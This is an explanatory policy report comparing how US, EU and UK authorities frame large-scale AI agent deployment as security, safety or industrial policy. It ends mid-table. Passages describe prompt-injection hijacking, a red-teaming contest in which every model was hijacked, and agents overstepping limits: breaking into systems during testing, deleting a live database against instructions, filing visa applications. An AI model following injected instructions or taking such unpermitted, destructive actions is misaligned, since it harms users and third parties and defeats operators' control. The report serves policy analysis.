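# How the United States, Europe and China classify large-scale AI agent deployment: security, safety or industrial policy

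## AI agents at scale and the three policy categories

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools, with limited human direction. People use agents to write software, sort their mail and buy goods, and companies use them to run parts of the business. Governments now have to decide what kind of public problem millions of agents acting on people's behalf present. Officials in the United States, Europe and China have treated large-scale deployment as a national security issue, a product safety issue and an industry to build, often all at once. The classification largely determines which ministry takes charge and which laws it can use, sometimes before anyone has drafted a rule specifically for agents.

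### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot responds to a question with text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent uses the same kind of language model, but surrounding software, called scaffolding, lets the model act. The user sets a goal, and the model proposes a step, such as opening a web page or sending a payment. The scaffolding carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next step. This loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or something else stops it.

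The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), CAISI described an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that gives the model tools. It asked only about systems whose actions make lasting changes outside themselves. It excluded chatbots, as well as systems that look up documents before answering but do not otherwise act on their own. This distinction is sensible because a chatbot's bad mortgage advice does harm only if somebody follows it, whereas an agent can file the wrong application itself.

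*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and ended the month at a loss. A later version, with a second agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices but then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5. The losses were small, but they built up over many decisions, and a regulator who inspected one of those decisions might have found little to object to.

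An AI agent may harm someone other than its user. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber and signals-intelligence agency, drew attention in August to an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

Unlike the gym assistant case, agent hijacking involves an attacker, who gets an agent to follow their instructions, often by hiding them in material the agent reads. For example, an agent that sorts its owner's mail has to read messages from strangers, and a stranger can write one that tells it to forward the owner's passwords. The model receives both the owner's request and the stranger's message as text, and cannot reliably tell which one has authority.

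Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot readily stop it. It can happen without an attacker. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as a hypothesised risk and groups it with ordinary malfunctions such as flawed code. Later in 2026, agents broke through restrictions during testing, and these incidents have made the risk look less remote.

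### Why numbers matter

Large-scale deployment means use by so many people or organisations that the combined effects become a public matter. Agents have probably reached that point. In February 2026, CAISI noted in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that agents could work alone for hours, debug code, manage calendars and shop. One vendor of general-purpose agents reported in 2026 that millions of people and thousands of companies used its systems. A total is harder to find. CAISI seems to have had none in January, when it asked industry whether agents were already in wide use on the open internet and how anyone could track the traffic.

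Some of the risk of deploying AI agents at scale comes from the access each agent has. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, lists privilege risks first. The usual remedy in computer security is to give each program only the access its task requires. But an agent is more useful when it can reach more of a person's mail, files and accounts. If millions of users each grant a little too much access, together they create a large target for attackers.

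Many agents also run on the same few models, so they can fail in the same way. If a thousand agents run on one model, a message that fools one of them has a fair chance of fooling the rest. In NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI reported on a public contest hosted by the security company Gray Swan, whose results CAISI helped to analyse. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models, the most capable models of the time. Every model was hijacked at least once. Certain attacks worked across models and tasks, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but not the reverse. Even so, some models were hijacked far more often than others.

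An agent may also hand part of its job to sub-agents or negotiate with an agent that works for somebody else, and its mistakes then become inputs to those agents. It is less clear how much this adds to the danger. CAISI raised this as an open question, asking which threats affect groups of agents but not single ones.

It can be unclear who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm, because one company trains the model, another may build the agent around it, and a third deploys it. Gardhouse and her co-authors call this the "many hands" problem. They argue that agents widen the gaps in what each company knows about the others' work, which makes it hard to assign duties in advance or liability afterwards.

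### Three framings and four questions

A security framing treats agents as a matter of hostile actors, state secrets, critical networks or national power. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, offer a clear specimen. The leaders from industry, government and civil society whom they consulted gave the highest importance to a national strategy for deterring foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Another part of the agenda deals with agents that attack the very systems they run on. (Several of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services, which they disclose.)

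A safety framing treats agents as products or systems that may harm people even when nobody intends it. This category includes the gym assistant and most of the European Union's AI Act, which follows older product-safety law in combining outright bans with checks before sale.

An industrial-policy framing treats agents as an industry whose growth and spread the state should promote, as China does with its adoption targets. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler et al., 2026) defines American industrial policy on AI as measures that strengthen competitiveness and economic resilience. One expert interviewed for the paper objected that safety and national security are goals, while industrial policy is only a tool. The objection is fair, because a government can subsidise agents to outpace a military rival. But when officials judge their own work by how many firms have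 adopted agents, growth has become a goal in practice, which justifies treating industrial policy as a separate category.

Four questions help to tell the framings apart in any law or policy: which harm or gain it cites, which agency leads, which legal power that agency uses, and what would count as success.

| | Security | Safety | Industrial policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm or gain | Sabotage, espionage, loss of national power | Injury, financial loss, unfair treatment | Growth, productivity, market share |
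| Lead agency | Defence, intelligence or cyber agency | Product, consumer or financial regulator | Economic planning, industry or commerce ministry |
| Legal power | Export controls, bans on state systems, blocked takeovers | Approval before sale, recalls, liability | Subsidies, procurement, adoption targets |
| Success | Adversaries fail or stay out | Fewer people come to harm | More firms and people use agents |

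These are typical answers, and real policies mix them. Where the answers conflict, the named harm is probably the weakest guide to a policy's category, since officials can put any danger into a preamble and doing so commits them to little compared with legal powers and measures of success.

In English, "security" can mean the defence of a nation or the protection of a computer system, and a rule about passwords is a security rule only in the second sense. The Chinese word *anquan* is broader still, because it covers both safety and security.

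### One document, several framings

CAISI's January request combines security, safety and industrial policy. Its title is about security, and its first concerns are hijacking and hidden backdoors in models. CAISI also raised public safety, consumer confidence and the danger that people would adopt AI too slowly, all within the opening paragraph. It later mentioned critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and "U.S. economic competitiveness". It also counted as a security risk a model that pursues the wrong objective without an attacker's interference, which most engineers would call a safety problem.

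The four questions classify this case fairly well. The vocabulary is that of security and the harms are mixed, but the other answers lean towards industrial policy. The lead agency, CAISI, is a standards unit in the Commerce Department, and the legal authority it cited covers research, best practices and helping industry improve product quality. CAISI asked for voluntary responses. Success would be agents that are secure enough for people to adopt. A month later, CAISI announced its standards initiative with the aim of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

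Carvão and colleagues found the same mixing on a larger scale. They measured how closely the language of 91 laws and policy documents, mostly American, matched five policy goals, and tested the pattern on 883 more. On a scale of 0 to 100, the US National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence law, scored about 60 for national security and 53 for safety and security. The EU's AI Act scored 61 for safety and security and 53 for national security. Twenty documents the team had picked as models of safety policy scored slightly higher on national security than on safety.

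These scores measure only which topics a text mentions, not what it does about them. The AI Act's score of 53, for example, doesn't reflect its exemption for systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes. Some overlap was inevitable because both scoring sheets include cybersecurity, and most scores fell between 40 and 65 partly because of how the method works. The results show only that the vocabularies overlap heavily and that wording alone is not enough to classify a policy.

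A single harm, like a single document, can fall into more than one category. The *International AI Safety Report* groups loss of control with malfunctions, which suggests a safety framing. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, classes it as a threat to national security, alongside cyberattacks on infrastructure. Yet Ortega's proposed remedy resembles safety regulation, because developers would have to make a case before deployment and notify a government agency of incidents afterwards.

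### What the security label does

A theory from international relations helps explain why the security label attracts politicians. In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that security is a particular type of politics and that almost any issue can be moved into it, a process they called securitisation. A leader declares a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state or its economy, and asks for measures outside the normal rules. Leaders whose audience accepts the claim get powers they could not have gained through ordinary politics; otherwise the issue stays under the normal rules.

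Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates this by comparing traffic accidents with terrorism. Governments handle traffic accidents with ordinary rules, but they have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights, even though traffic accidents kill many more people each year.

When AI agents are treated as a security issue, the thing under threat might be the payment system, the power grid or a country's lead in AI. The exceptional measure might be a ban on a foreign agent without the usual hearing, or an exemption from rules that would otherwise apply. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how politicians and AI companies equate leadership in AI with national security, and argues that this creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". A security framing can therefore lead to either tighter or looser controls.

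The theory also does not show whether the threat is real. Baele and Thomson explain in *Securitization Theory* that scholars in this tradition set that question aside and study how people come to see something as a threat. A scholar can prove that a minister used alarming language to win new powers without learning whether hijacked agents could bring down a payment system. Answering that question requires test results and incident records. The theory's founders mostly regarded securitisation as bad for democracy. Critics have replied that some dangers, such as climate change, warrant emergency treatment, and anyone who thinks the danger from agents is grave could argue the same.

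The theory also offers little explanation of what governments do after they raise the alarm, which Guo and Zhang (2026) try to address in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*. They mapped which words appear near one another in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was most closely associated with "health" in the EU texts and "robustness" in the American ones, while *anquan* was most closely associated with "stability" in the Chinese ones. They conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same names. Word proximity is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The texts also cover AI in general rather than agents specifically, and the American set includes an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The narrower point that a shared word is poor evidence of a shared policy seems right.

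### The authorities and a test case

A handful of bodies do most of the classifying:

- **CAISI** tests AI models and works on standards for the US government, within NIST.
- **CISA** is the US civilian cyber agency and co-wrote the six-agency guidance on agents.
- **The AI Office**, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.
- **Market surveillance authorities** in each EU country share enforcement of the Act with the AI Office.
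- **The UK AI Security Institute** tests frontier models for the British government.
- **The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)** regulates the internet.
- **The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC)** is China's economic planning body.
- **The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT)** oversees Chinese industry, and issued the national policy on agents jointly with the CAC and NDRC in May 2026.

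A single example makes the comparison easier. Suppose a large retail bank lets an AI agent assess and approve consumer loans for millions of customers, using a model rented from an outside developer. An applicant uploads payslips and bank statements. The agent reads them, fetches a credit report, sets an interest rate, and pays out the loan or refuses it. Employees see only complaints and a small sample of decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes agents as suited to repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. Lending is repetitive, but it is not low-risk, because a wrong refusal can prevent someone from getting a car or a flat.

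A security official would worry about payslips with hidden instructions to approve the loan, about who owns the developer, and about keeping the financial records of millions of people in one system. A safety regulator would ask whether, even without an attacker, the agent rejects sound applicants, treats some groups worse than others, or lends to people who cannot repay. If several banks rent the same model, they may all reject an applicant it misjudges, who would have no easy way to learn whether the bank, the developer or the credit report was at fault. An industry ministry would be interested in cheaper credit and a large customer for a domestic AI company. If the bank doubles the number of loans the agent approves, the ministry can report a success within the year, but the safety regulator may have to wait for the first defaults to judge whether the loans were sound.

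## How United States authorities classify agents

Since mid-2025, US officials have described AI agents mostly as a market to win or as a security problem involving hackers and foreign powers. They paid little attention to unintended harm until the summer of 2026, when agents being tested began breaking into other organisations' computers. Most federal texts concern AI in general, and only a few mention agents by name.

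### From safety institute to standards centre

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. The new centre's six tasks included writing guidelines, signing voluntary testing agreements with developers and looking for backdoors in AI systems from adversary countries. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

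The harms in that list fit the security framing because each involves a weapon or an attacker. The answers to the other three questions point to industrial policy. The Commerce Department is the lead agency and works by agreement with companies, and one measure of success is "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, was pleased that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. Each is right about part of the statement. Under either name, the centre would be interested in a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon. But a loan agent that rejects creditworthy applicants doesn't fit easily into any of the six tasks, unless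 an adversary supplied the model. Carvao's reading seems closer for agents, because much of the harm they do doesn't require an adversary.

### Security as a condition of adoption

CAISI's AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched on 17 February 2026, is specifically about agents. In the launch text, NIST argued that agents are useful only if they can work with outside systems and an organisation's own data. If people doubt that agents are reliable, or if different companies' agents cannot work together, NIST expected "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". It reasoned that standards would build trust, which would lead more people to use agents.

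The initiative has three parts: standards written by industry, with American leadership in the international bodies that approve them; open-source protocols that let agents work together; and research on agent security and identity. From April, CAISI planned to hold sessions with companies on what was keeping each sector from adopting AI. Everything in the initiative is voluntary. On its standing page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST also promises security tests that consumers could use to compare agents. These tests are the closest the initiative comes to ordinary product safety.

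Officials here treat security as a means to adoption, and they want to avoid scaring people away from agents. Protecting users and winning customers often require the same work, so this approach may matter little when a shopping agent is hijacked, because its owner will notice the missing money and complain. It matters more when the person harmed isn't the customer. If a bank's loan agent wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant may never find out about the mistake, and the bank would remain confident in the agent.

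### Agents as a risk to networks and a tool for defending them

The White House published *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) on 6 March. It has seven pages and six priorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). Under the priority on new technology, the administration promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes a plan for agents and other tools that detect and disrupt foreign threats by themselves. The administration also wants to protect the data centres and models on which AI runs and to counter foreign AI platforms that "censor, surveil, and mislead their users", so whether it treats an AI system as an asset or a threat depends a good deal on who owns the system.

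President Trump's cyber strategy is a security text in almost every respect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) notes that the strategy treats cybersecurity as a domain of conflict, in which the United States will punish hostile states and criminal groups, by means other than hacking if necessary. One of its six priorities, reducing the burden of cybersecurity rules on companies, is less typical of a security text. The stated reason is that cyber defence "should not be reduced to a costly checklist".

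Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, went further in giving security agencies responsibility for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the order presents AI as both a strategic asset and a new route for attackers. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has a section on deploying frontier models securely, which assigns the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cyber agency CISA. The Commerce Department, through NIST, is only one of the offices they must consult.

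The Commerce Department judges success by whether people use agents, while the cyber and defence agencies judge it by whether they keep intruders out. The division isn't clean, since Commerce's CAISI also tests foreign models and works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The cyber agencies don't have a single view of agents either. The six-agency guidance that CISA co-wrote warns against excessive access, but an agent that defends a network needs a great deal of access, which anyone who hijacked it could also use. *Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) says such an agent may have to block connections, revoke credentials, isolate systems and redirect traffic almost instantly.

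Baldoni discusses a White House memorandum of August 2026 that lets vetted American companies carry out specified online surveillance of foreign criminal organisations. The government must approve every operation in writing. The memorandum is about crime, but Baldoni thinks its principle suits agents. Governments would decide in advance when the company hosting an agent may suspend it or cut off its access, and any action beyond the company's own systems would need government authorisation.

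Military agents raise questions of safety as well as security. In October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, urged Congress to use the yearly defence law to hold the Pentagon to safety, ethics and its legal obligations.

In June 2025, the month CAISI was renamed, *The Rise of Agentic AI* (Atir, 2025) argued that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy should coordinate the many agencies with a stake in agents before private companies settled the standards. In October 2026, Trump gave the coordinating job to the director of national intelligence instead. By then, the science office's director had been assigned to define "Super Intelligence".

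### The "Super Intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14434, covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change existing regulations or contracts. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.

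The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reproduces the order's full text and describes the change as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. The text supports this description and, of the three framings, fits only industrial policy. Its opening section is about American leadership, creativity and "limitless opportunities". It does not mention hackers, accidents or agents, although an OpenAI system had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

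The order has little legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that it changes no statute, imposes no duties on private parties and carries no penalty. For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same meaning as artificial intelligence in the existing statute: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that humans define. This definition covers both agents and spam filters, and it does not distinguish a system that recommends a payment from one that sends it. The phrase about human-defined objectives also does not quite fit agents that set tasks for other agents.

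A new definition could change this. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until late November, to propose one. Arnold & Porter notes that the order does not require the White House to publish the proposal. Only Congress can amend the statute. If the new definition included a system's ability to act, agents could become a separate legal category.

AI researchers and companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds, but the executive branch uses it for all AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, which under the executive branch's definition would mean banning all AI. Federal agencies have mostly complied with the renaming, but not consistently. Half of the 12 science projects in an Energy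 Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their names. California's governor told state agencies to keep the old term.

### Official language after the summer's incidents

Official language did change after the summer, mainly about who is responsible. In the cyber strategy and the June order, the main danger is people who attack AI systems or use them to attack. By October officials were talking about products that misbehave. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had just become head of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. Asked about AI products that hack websites, he said, "If your product does that, you are responsible." MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) links the remark to a case in which Anthropic's agents, during testing, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department.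 Clayton cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory incident reporting.

That is the language of product safety, and it came from the country's chief intelligence official. The Justice Department made a similar move. The memorandum founding its own task force in October was about "misuse" of AI by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. That term focuses on the people using the system. By November, one of the task force's leaders also wanted to press companies to keep safeguards over how their systems behave, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

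The order of priorities changed much less. On taking the job, Clayton said "the risk of not being first is high," according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. Under the task force's charter, industry remains the main manager of risk and the task force looks for stronger responses under existing legal powers, according to the Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027. The vice chairs include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, and a senior defence official. But the committees that Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* lists after the first meeting cover incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability, with none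 dedicated to unfair or careless decisions about individuals.

Trump's own tone softened slightly. He had earlier dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). On 4 December he said the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful". It is hard to say how much of the change is due to the incidents, because they coincided with an election campaign in which voters were angry about data centres and worried about their jobs. The interest in mandatory reporting does seem to come from the incidents, since the task force is reviewing how companies report hacks and breaches.

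### The loan agent under federal rules

Most of the federal law that would cover the bank's loan agent was written before agents existed and applies to the lender, whether a person or software makes the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics, and entitles refused applicants to the reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender to tell applicants when a credit report counted against them. An agent makes the duty to give reasons harder to meet, because the model's explanation of a refusal may not describe what actually produced it.

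Leaving the loan agent to lending law is consistent with the administration's preference, as described by the law firm Goodwin (2026), for existing regulators and industry-led standards over a new federal regime for AI. On the security side, the cyber strategy, as quoted by SecurityWeek, names financial systems among the critical infrastructure that needs protection.

On 3 December 2026 the Justice Department added guidance for prosecutors on companies that build or use AI. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), the guidance emphasises limits on automated authority, continuous monitoring and independent testing. It covers a bank that rents its model. The limits on authority seem to fit agents well, since they concern what a system may do before a person approves. The guidance tells prosecutors how to judge a company's compliance programme and creates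 no new offence, so it would matter to the bank mainly once an investigation had begun.

| Federal text | What it means for the loan agent | Written for agents? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No discrimination, and reasons for each refusal | No |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Notice when a credit report counts against an applicant | No |
| Justice Department guidance | Prosecutors look at limits on authority, monitoring and testing | No, covers AI in general |
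| Cyber strategy | The bank's systems are critical infrastructure | Only where it promotes agents for network defence |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Guidelines that the bank may choose to follow | Yes |

The only text in the table devoted entirely to agents is voluntary. Bank supervisors also examine how lenders manage their models, and any rule they set for agents would bind banks far more tightly than a NIST guideline. The useful protections for a loan applicant come from lending law, which treats an agent as one more way for a bank to reach a decision.

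### Does a security framing weaken regulation?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view, every month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri's main American example is a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which passed the House of Representatives in May 2025 but never became law. Its supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China.

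Abiri accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it. It would do so only if a lead in AI lasts, rules slow innovation, and racing without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri disputes all three. As evidence that a lead may not last, Abiri cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. Abiri also argues that rules need not slow innovation, because companies report that clear rules help them plan and environmental standards did not ruin carmakers. One review that Abiri cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, which is good evidence that rules do little harm but weaker evidence that they help. Finally, Abiri argues that deregulation makes a country less safe by removing the disclosure duties, liability and testing that would limit cyberattacks and disinformation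 now, and biological weapons or uncontrollable systems later.

The argument that leads are short-lived also weakens the case for strict rules on American developers. If a rival can match a new capability within months, such rules won't delay the rival for long. Abiri's case is stronger for rules on deployment, because a limit on what a bank's agent may do without approval protects the bank's customers whatever Chinese companies build.

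Two Washington think tanks share the worry about China but still want more work on security. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, in *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), argues that Americans will use agents productively only if they trust them. It asks NIST for a framework that sorts uses of agents by risk, and wants people to be able to inspect agents' actions and trace them to whoever is responsible. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, by Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, argues that agents would make American companies more productive and soldiers "more lethal", but that institutions hold back because agents are hard to control. It cites an agent at the startup Replit that deleted a live database against explicit instructions, and an AI safety director at Meta who had to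 run to her computer to stop an agent from deleting her inbox.

Neither example involves an attacker, but Crovitz and colleagues still count such "misbehaviors" as a security problem, alongside hijacking and the poisoning of training data. They want security standards for frontier developers and for institutions that use agents, more research on reliability, and government assurance that developers can share information about threats without breaking antitrust law. These proposals include a fair amount of safety policy, in terms that an administration hostile to regulation can accept.

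The evidence for the underlying claim that insecurity slows adoption is weak. Crovitz and colleagues rely on CAISI's statement that security concerns "hinder adoption today" in government agencies, and on an industry report in which organisations blamed delays on the lack of standards. This evidence consists of the reasons people gave, and a company that finds agents too expensive might prefer to cite security. Millions of people had adopted agents by early 2026, before NIST had produced its standards. The claim is more believable for government agencies, where an official who approves a disastrous agent can expect to take the blame.

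The government's actions in 2026 support Abiri's account of the rhetoric. Trump resisted tighter regulation because he said a slowdown could help Chinese firms, AFP reported, and the Justice Department's task force is to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". But security arguments have also supported regulation. When Lutnick renamed the safety institute, he complained that earlier officials had imposed regulation "under the guise of national security". Some of the firmer demands of 2026 also came from the security side, including written approval for each private cyber operation and Clayton's interest in mandatory reporting, while CAISI kept to voluntary standards. A security framing probably leads officials to loosen the rules when they fear falling behind a rival and to tighten them when they fear a break-in to a particular network, but neither fear gives them much reason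 to examine unfair loan refusals.

The think tanks' view is harder to test. CAISI had adopted the same reasoning before either brief appeared, so the launch of the initiative is not evidence that they persuaded anyone. The summer's incidents came a few months later, and better standards for customers would probably not have prevented them, because they happened while developers were testing their own agents. The development standards that Crovitz and colleagues propose are more relevant, but they are mostly meant to stop outsiders from getting in and corrupting a model, not to keep agents from getting out, as they did in the summer.

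Many Americans do distrust AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by the Hindustan Times, 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. But much of the backlash is about electricity prices and jobs, and securing agents against hijacking does not prevent them from replacing workers.

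## How the European Union and the United Kingdom classify agents

The European Union classifies an AI agent mainly by what its provider sells it to do. The AI Act is modelled on the EU's safety laws for products such as toys and lifts, and it lets authorities take AI systems off the market. British officials chose the word "security" over "safety" when they renamed the country's AI testing body in February 2025.

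### Why EU law starts from products and rights

The EU has only the powers its member states have given it. They gave it broad powers over the single market but kept national security for themselves, under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. The AI Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites that article as the reason for excluding national security. Lawmakers also excluded military uses, partly because they considered public international law a better framework for lethal force.

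Negotiators settled the wording of the exclusion late in the talks, according to Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law. The exclusion covers AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by private firms or public bodies. A contractor that runs agents solely for an intelligence service is therefore outside the Act. But most agents are general tools, and a company that sells the same agent to an army and a parcel service still has to follow the Act for the parcel service.

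*The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), by the digital-rights network EDRi, calls the result a "dangerous grey area" because the line between national security and police work is often blurry. An agent that profiles suspects from their messages would probably be high-risk under the Act if police used it in an investigation, but the Act would impose no duties on an intelligence agency using the same agent for national security. Governments don't have the final say on where the line falls, however. Verfassungsblog notes that the EU's Court of Justice has long attached conditions to such national security claims.

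This division of powers explains much of the EU's preference for a safety framing. President Trump could give the National Security Agency a leading role in AI by executive order. The European Commission, which proposes and helps enforce EU law, has no such agency, so it has to address hacking largely through market rules.

The AI Act's stated aims are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. The European Commission's *AI Act* page adds an economic aim, because the Commission expects trustworthy AI to increase investment and adoption. NIST used the same reasoning for its agent standards, but unlike the AI Act, those standards are voluntary.

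### How the Act classifies an agent

*How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission's official answer on its help desk for companies, states that the Act neither defines agents nor treats them as a separate category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks. Once the model has an interface, the whole is normally an "AI system". The Act's definition of that term resembles the American one, but it mentions autonomy and allows a system's objectives to be "explicit or implicit", so it more easily covers an agent that gets its tasks from another agent.

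The first step is to check the agent against nine banned practices, which include social scoring and certain kinds of predictive policing. For agents, the Commission highlights the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and warns that developers may need to build in safeguards against such conduct. An agent instructed only to increase sales, for example, might pressure lonely customers because that raises sales, even though nobody programmed it to.

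The next step is to decide whether the system is high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as surgical robots. Others are high-risk because their use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Autonomy alone does not make a system high-risk, so the high-risk rules would normally cover a simple program that ranks job applicants but not an agent that runs a vending machine unsupervised.

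A rule based on intended purpose is hard to apply to agents that can do almost anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, tries to address this by treating high-risk uses as intended if a provider markets a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude them. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertisements show its agent sorting CVs. A customer who uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose can legally become its provider and take on a provider's duties.

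Under the draft guidelines, a company also could not avoid the high-risk class by splitting a sensitive decision among several agents with harmless-looking tasks, because the European Commission would assess agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system. Adding a human reviewer would not help either, because the purpose stays the same. Providers can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory work, such as translating an application for benefits, but not for systems that profile people. The guidelines, which the Commission still listed as a draft in August, are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

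People must be told when they are dealing with AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. For example, an agent that telephones a restaurant to book a table must make clear that it is not a person. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, mentioned agents alongside chatbots in the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). If an agent deals only with other software, there seems to be nobody to inform.

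Systems that fall into none of these groups face no requirements under the Act. While preparing its proposal, the European Commission estimated that 85 per cent of AI systems would face none. That estimate predates the spread of agents. The share may be lower if the draft's approach to general-purpose systems is kept and providers do not carefully exclude the sensitive uses.

The Act classifies the model inside an agent separately. The most capable general-purpose models count as having systemic risk, meaning that harm from them could spread widely across the EU. The main test is the computing power used in training, but the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. The model's autonomy and use of tools, the abilities that make agents distinctive, can then be decisive. The designation applies to the model and gives its developer extra duties to assess and reduce risks, but another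 company may decide which tools and accounts the agent can reach.

Much of the security framing in EU law comes from these model rules. They address harms including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The chemical, biological and cyber harms are close to the "demonstrable risks" that the US Commerce Department assigned CAISI to study. The Commission also mentioned recent public concern about AI acting outside human control.

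### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans |
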